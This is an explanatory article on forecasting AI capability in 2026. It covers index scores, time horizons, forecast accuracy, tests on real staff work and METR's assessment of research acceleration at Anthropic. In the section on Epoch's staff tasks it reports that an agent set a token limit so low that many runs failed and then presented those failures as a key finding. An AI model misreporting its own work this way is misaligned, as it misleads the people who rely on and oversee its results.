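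However, the method often gave false alarms. In simulations with constant progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the pace has doubled, and that the method detects every doubling. Out of 100 cases, it would give 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which is also a sensible way to treat Fable 5.2's score.

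### The record of short-range projections

Trend projections are least accurate when developers change how they make models. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the most awkward date, September 2024, and found that extending the existing trend would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. On the current index, the underestimate looks much larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130 in June 2024. At the 6 points a year that Epoch gives for non-reasoning models, the best model of August 2025 would have scored about 137, but GPT-5 scored 150. The November nowcast started from a record only two months old, which limits the error a wrong trend can cause.

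People's forecasts can also be compared with outcomes. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents were fairly junior AI professionals, and the group as a whole expected rapid progress.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
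| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores (Cybench, OSWorld, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified), the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. That is a good record for a year ahead, although on SWE-bench Verified the median forecast was barely better than assuming no change.

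Some of the outcomes have since become doubtful. The FrontierMath forecast almost matched the published score, but that score came from a version with faulty problems. Rescaled to account for them, 40.7% becomes about 71%, so the forecast was far too low as an estimate of how much of the sound mathematics models could do. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's later audit implied a maximum score of around 84%, below the forecast of 88%. Epoch's article first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. A log of nowcasts therefore needs to include the vintage of each outcome.

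Forecasts of events outside the benchmarks were worse. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure included a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even from that base, the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters assumed would have given only $19 billion. Forecasters also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. Their median probabilities for three increases were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three happened. Answering 50% every time would have done slightly better on the usual measure, average squared error, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

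Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in that survey, forecast in January that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours. On 5 March she wrote that this already felt "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. It had also solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

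She also doubted that the unit would still be meaningful at that length. Several people can divide a month-long software project among themselves, so an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to handle much larger projects piece by piece.

With less than a month of 2026 left, Cotra's January median is clearly too low, but her March guess could still be right. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in early September and the reported doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the frontier will reach about 85 hours by the end of December. The conversion from the ECI gives 120 hours for Fable 5.2, with a range of 45 to 330 hours that includes Cotra's March guess but not her January median.

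## Checking the estimates against real work and unreleased models

The conversion from the ECI puts Claude Fable 5.2's horizon at about 120 hours, or three working weeks. A model that could do three weeks of any office job, even if it succeeded only half the time, could take over much of the work at a small research group. Epoch AI tested this in November by giving Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

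### Tasks from Epoch's staff

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do tasks he did regularly in his job, and they failed every one. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes repeating such tests to see how quickly AI improves, and Epoch has since extended the idea to other people's jobs.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch marked the results against a list of requirements that it would also apply to a person, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

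That average overstates how close the models are to employees. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. Under a pass-or-fail rule like METR's, the leading models therefore scored 0 out of 11. With so few tasks, a true success rate as high as 24% could still produce that result. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

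In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Both mistakes would be hard for an automatic grader to catch.

Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If that task had been included with full marks, the average would have been about 68%. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, its average will understate progress, so the list of removed tasks is worth tracking alongside the score.

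People who use the models for other work can judge them more favorably. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He asked it for the most impressive thing it could make and judged the resulting video to be expert-level. His request let the model choose what to make, whereas Epoch needed particular pieces of work. Mollick also found that the model falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, in ways that are harder to describe than simple errors.

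Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be acceptable. In March 2026, METR reported in one of its *Notes* that maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed its tests. At that rate, a model that scores 80% would produce acceptable changes for about 40% of the tasks, although some of the rejected changes might have become acceptable after feedback.

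### Judgment, and help from a newer model

METR's November update included tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models rated arguments less well than people did.

Models still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can be competent even if METR wouldn't use it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because each result depends on an expert's opinion.

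Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people with their work. METR's first such study compared developers working with and without AI, and found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with a follow-up that used newer tools. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected AI to help them most were probably the most likely to decline, which would make the measured benefit too small. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure the time they spent on each task.

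METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. The pilot randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This is a large gain for two models released about four months apart, and it fits their order on Epoch's index (162.5 and 155.0). But it comes from a single task with an easily measured goal. If half of a researcher's job is such work and the rest doesn't change, the whole job gets only about 1.3 times faster. The pilot also doesn't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI.

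### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the public estimates are far too high. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) points out that METR's horizons come from tasks a computer can mark, which favors clear-cut problems over messy ones. Forecasters still extend those horizons to predict when AI will do work that takes people months or years. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

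Naam compares the forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. He predicts horizons at 80% success from the ECI and divides them by the companies' own figures. For the companies' own models, the predictions are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. His prediction for the best model of 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives the internal horizons, and multiplying those horizons by 33 and 41 gives the rest of the table.

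| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Company's models, predicted from the ECI | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |
| Best model of 1 September, predicted from the ECI | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either kind of forecast implied. He concludes that forecasters should now rely on data from real work and that Anthropic in particular should publish more of it.

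OpenAI's figures come from work that employees assigned to agents. Its post *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers how much staff use agents, where researchers spend their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Naam takes Google's figure from the Gemini 4 Argon documentation and treats it as the same kind of evidence from everyday use.

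METR gives every model the same tasks, but the mix of work inside a company changes as staff learn what agents can do. If employees give a better model harder problems, its success rate may hardly change, and OpenAI's internal horizon could grow more slowly than the models improve. The success rate could also overstate a model's ability if staff don't give it the tasks they expect it to fail.

The choice of 80% success also makes the gap look larger. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two figures, 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about 2.8 hours (the middle of the two-to-four-hour range), gives a slope of 0.58 and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes. Astra's predicted 50% horizon was 35 hours, 16 times as long. The ratio at 80% is about the same if Astra's curve is as flat as the one METR measured for Opus 4.6. Naam's figure of 33 apparently comes from a steeper curve, which puts the predicted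 80% horizon closer to the 50% one.

### Three replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections from critics. The first is that the ECI may predict horizons poorly, and its prediction for Astra is indeed uncertain, ranging from 14 to 90 hours at 50% success. But a comparison that doesn't use the ECI still shows a gap. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. That is six times OpenAI's internal figure, and OpenAI's staff presumably had stronger models by autumn.

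Part of the remaining gap may come from how each organization measures the time people take. METR uses the time a newcomer would need. If OpenAI's task lengths are for employees who already know the code, and a newcomer would take three times as long, 12 minutes would become 36 in METR's terms. The six-fold gap would then shrink to two-fold, and Naam's figure of 33 would fall to 11.

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's models with predictions for the same models. Anthropic also wasn't far ahead on public tests. On 23 October, Epoch AI ranked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 joint first, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind at 166. An Anthropic lead could matter more for the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company.

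The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is stronger than it sounds. An employee may ask for something the data can't show, or leave out a password the agent needs. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85) to succeed on 80% of all tasks. That raises the required odds from 4:1 to 16:1. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon becomes ten times shorter.

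If 18% of tasks were impossible, that alone would explain Naam's factor of 33. But the 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks and would only halve, leaving agents about eight times below the prediction for Astra. To explain the whole gap at 50%, about 40% of tasks would have to be impossible, which is hard to believe of work that researchers actually want done.

Naam is right that time horizons measured on METR's tasks overstate what agents do unaided in real research, but a factor of 33 is probably too high. The evidence fits a factor between about 2 and 16, and the gap probably varies a lot between kinds of work. If OpenAI's training-run checks and inference tasks take people about equally long, the difference between 79% and 25% success corresponds to a roughly 60-fold difference in horizon.

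Benchmarks still do some things better than company records. They let outsiders compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and they put Fable 5.1 and Astra near the top before Epoch's staff tasks did the same. Fable 5, which scores higher than Opus 4.6, also made people faster in METR's pilot. An agent with a low 80% horizon can still be useful. If it has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task and its work takes 20 minutes to check, trying the agent first takes a person about two hours on average, including doing the task by hand after a failure. Some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day, which suggests the company finds the results worth paying for.

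If the gap stays constant at a factor of 16, real work trails the benchmarks by four doublings, or about 14 months at the latest reported rate. If the gap is growing, as Naam claims, real work would fall further behind each year, which would be a more serious problem for forecasters. Four months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, isn't enough to establish that the gap is growing.

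### Why the public frontier lags

Benchmarks can overstate how well released models do real work. But scores for released models also understate the frontier, because companies usually have a better model that is still going through safety tests and preparation for release. OpenAI showed its o3 preview almost four months before it released a version of o3. At Epoch's rate of 14 ECI points a year, scores rise by nearly five points in four months.

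Companies also keep some models for themselves. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post about a document that Anthropic published in August, describes a "Model 2" intended only for internal use. Anthropic called it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built it for research and didn't give it the broad skills that the index measures. If so, even a company's own index can fail to reflect an important advance.

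Outside evaluators usually see unreleased models late and briefly. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before release and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got much better access for a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

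The main measurement was the company's version of the ECI, called AECI. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been only about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

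When the trend line includes models from all developers rather than only Anthropic's, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the trend that includes competitors could be the misleading one.

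Epoch's public index gives a rough check. This table uses the November values and starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the index in June 2024.

| | June 2024 | Autumn 2025 | November 2026 | Points a year, before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 130 | 148 | 174 | 14, then 23 | 1.7 |
| Best model from any company | 130 | 151 | 174 | 16, then 21 | 1.3 |

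The same pattern appears without any private data. It also suggests a third explanation, that Anthropic was about three points behind in autumn 2025 and had caught up a year later, which steepened its line more than the industry's. Each speed-up depends on only three scores, though. If Anthropic's middle score were up to three points higher or lower, its speed-up would be between 1.3 and 2.2.

Outsiders can't check the rest of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both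 organizations were very unsure how to read it. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". Nobody outside the two organizations can check the redacted November evidence for similar mistakes.

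According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's August report said AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version conceded that the factor might plausibly exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

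One public indicator is much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa has argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents more than double individual researchers' productivity. Even if he is right, the models won't necessarily improve twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power and how long experiments take.

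### Why Anthropic's index can't be read on Epoch's scale

Anthropic's index uses the same kind of statistics as Epoch's, but the two have different tests and units, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A common shortcut is to shift one scale until a model scored on both has the same score on each. Naam reportedly did this for Claude Mythos Preview, using an older Claude Opus model to align the scales.

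Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Opus 4.6 scores 155 on Epoch's index and 150 on Anthropic's, and an unreleased model scores 160 on Anthropic's. Adding the five-point gap between Opus 4.6's scores puts the new model at 165 on Epoch's index. But if each point on Anthropic's index is worth 1.2 on Epoch's, its score should be 167. Scoring a second model on both indexes would reveal this difference in scale.

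Adding more shared models cannot correct for a difference in what the indices measure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its scores relative to Epoch's. METR also notes that the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated, so its highest scores are the least certain. A ratio such as 1.9 is easier to compare across indices than a score, because changing the size of the unit affects both growth rates equally.

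Google also has its own index, and in October it reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's report on the findings, the index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind later called AI's help a major factor in the lab's recent gains, which seems to conflict with the October findings.

The two statements are compatible if progress is getting harder and AI's help only keeps the pace steady, or if the help became important after October. Google's finding doesn't contradict METR's either, because the companies use different indices and may themselves differ. But Google's finding is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

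### Stating the scope of an estimate

News reports tend to leave out the conditions that make these figures meaningful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's narrower finding concerned scores on well-specified tasks and was quite uncertain.

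A careful statement of AI capability names the models and says whether they are publicly available, whether the evidence comes from tests or real work, and what date it applies to. It also includes the success rate for a time horizon or the comparison period for a speed-up.

| Short version | Version with its scope |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the best models. | In November 2026, they led the public models on Epoch's index of test scores. Neither met Epoch's standard for its own staff's work. |
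| OpenAI's agents can do 12-minute tasks. | On work assigned by OpenAI's staff in 2026, agents succeeded about 80% of the time at 12 minutes of human work and 46% of the time at two to four hours. |
| Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast. | On Anthropic's internal index of test scores, its models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). |
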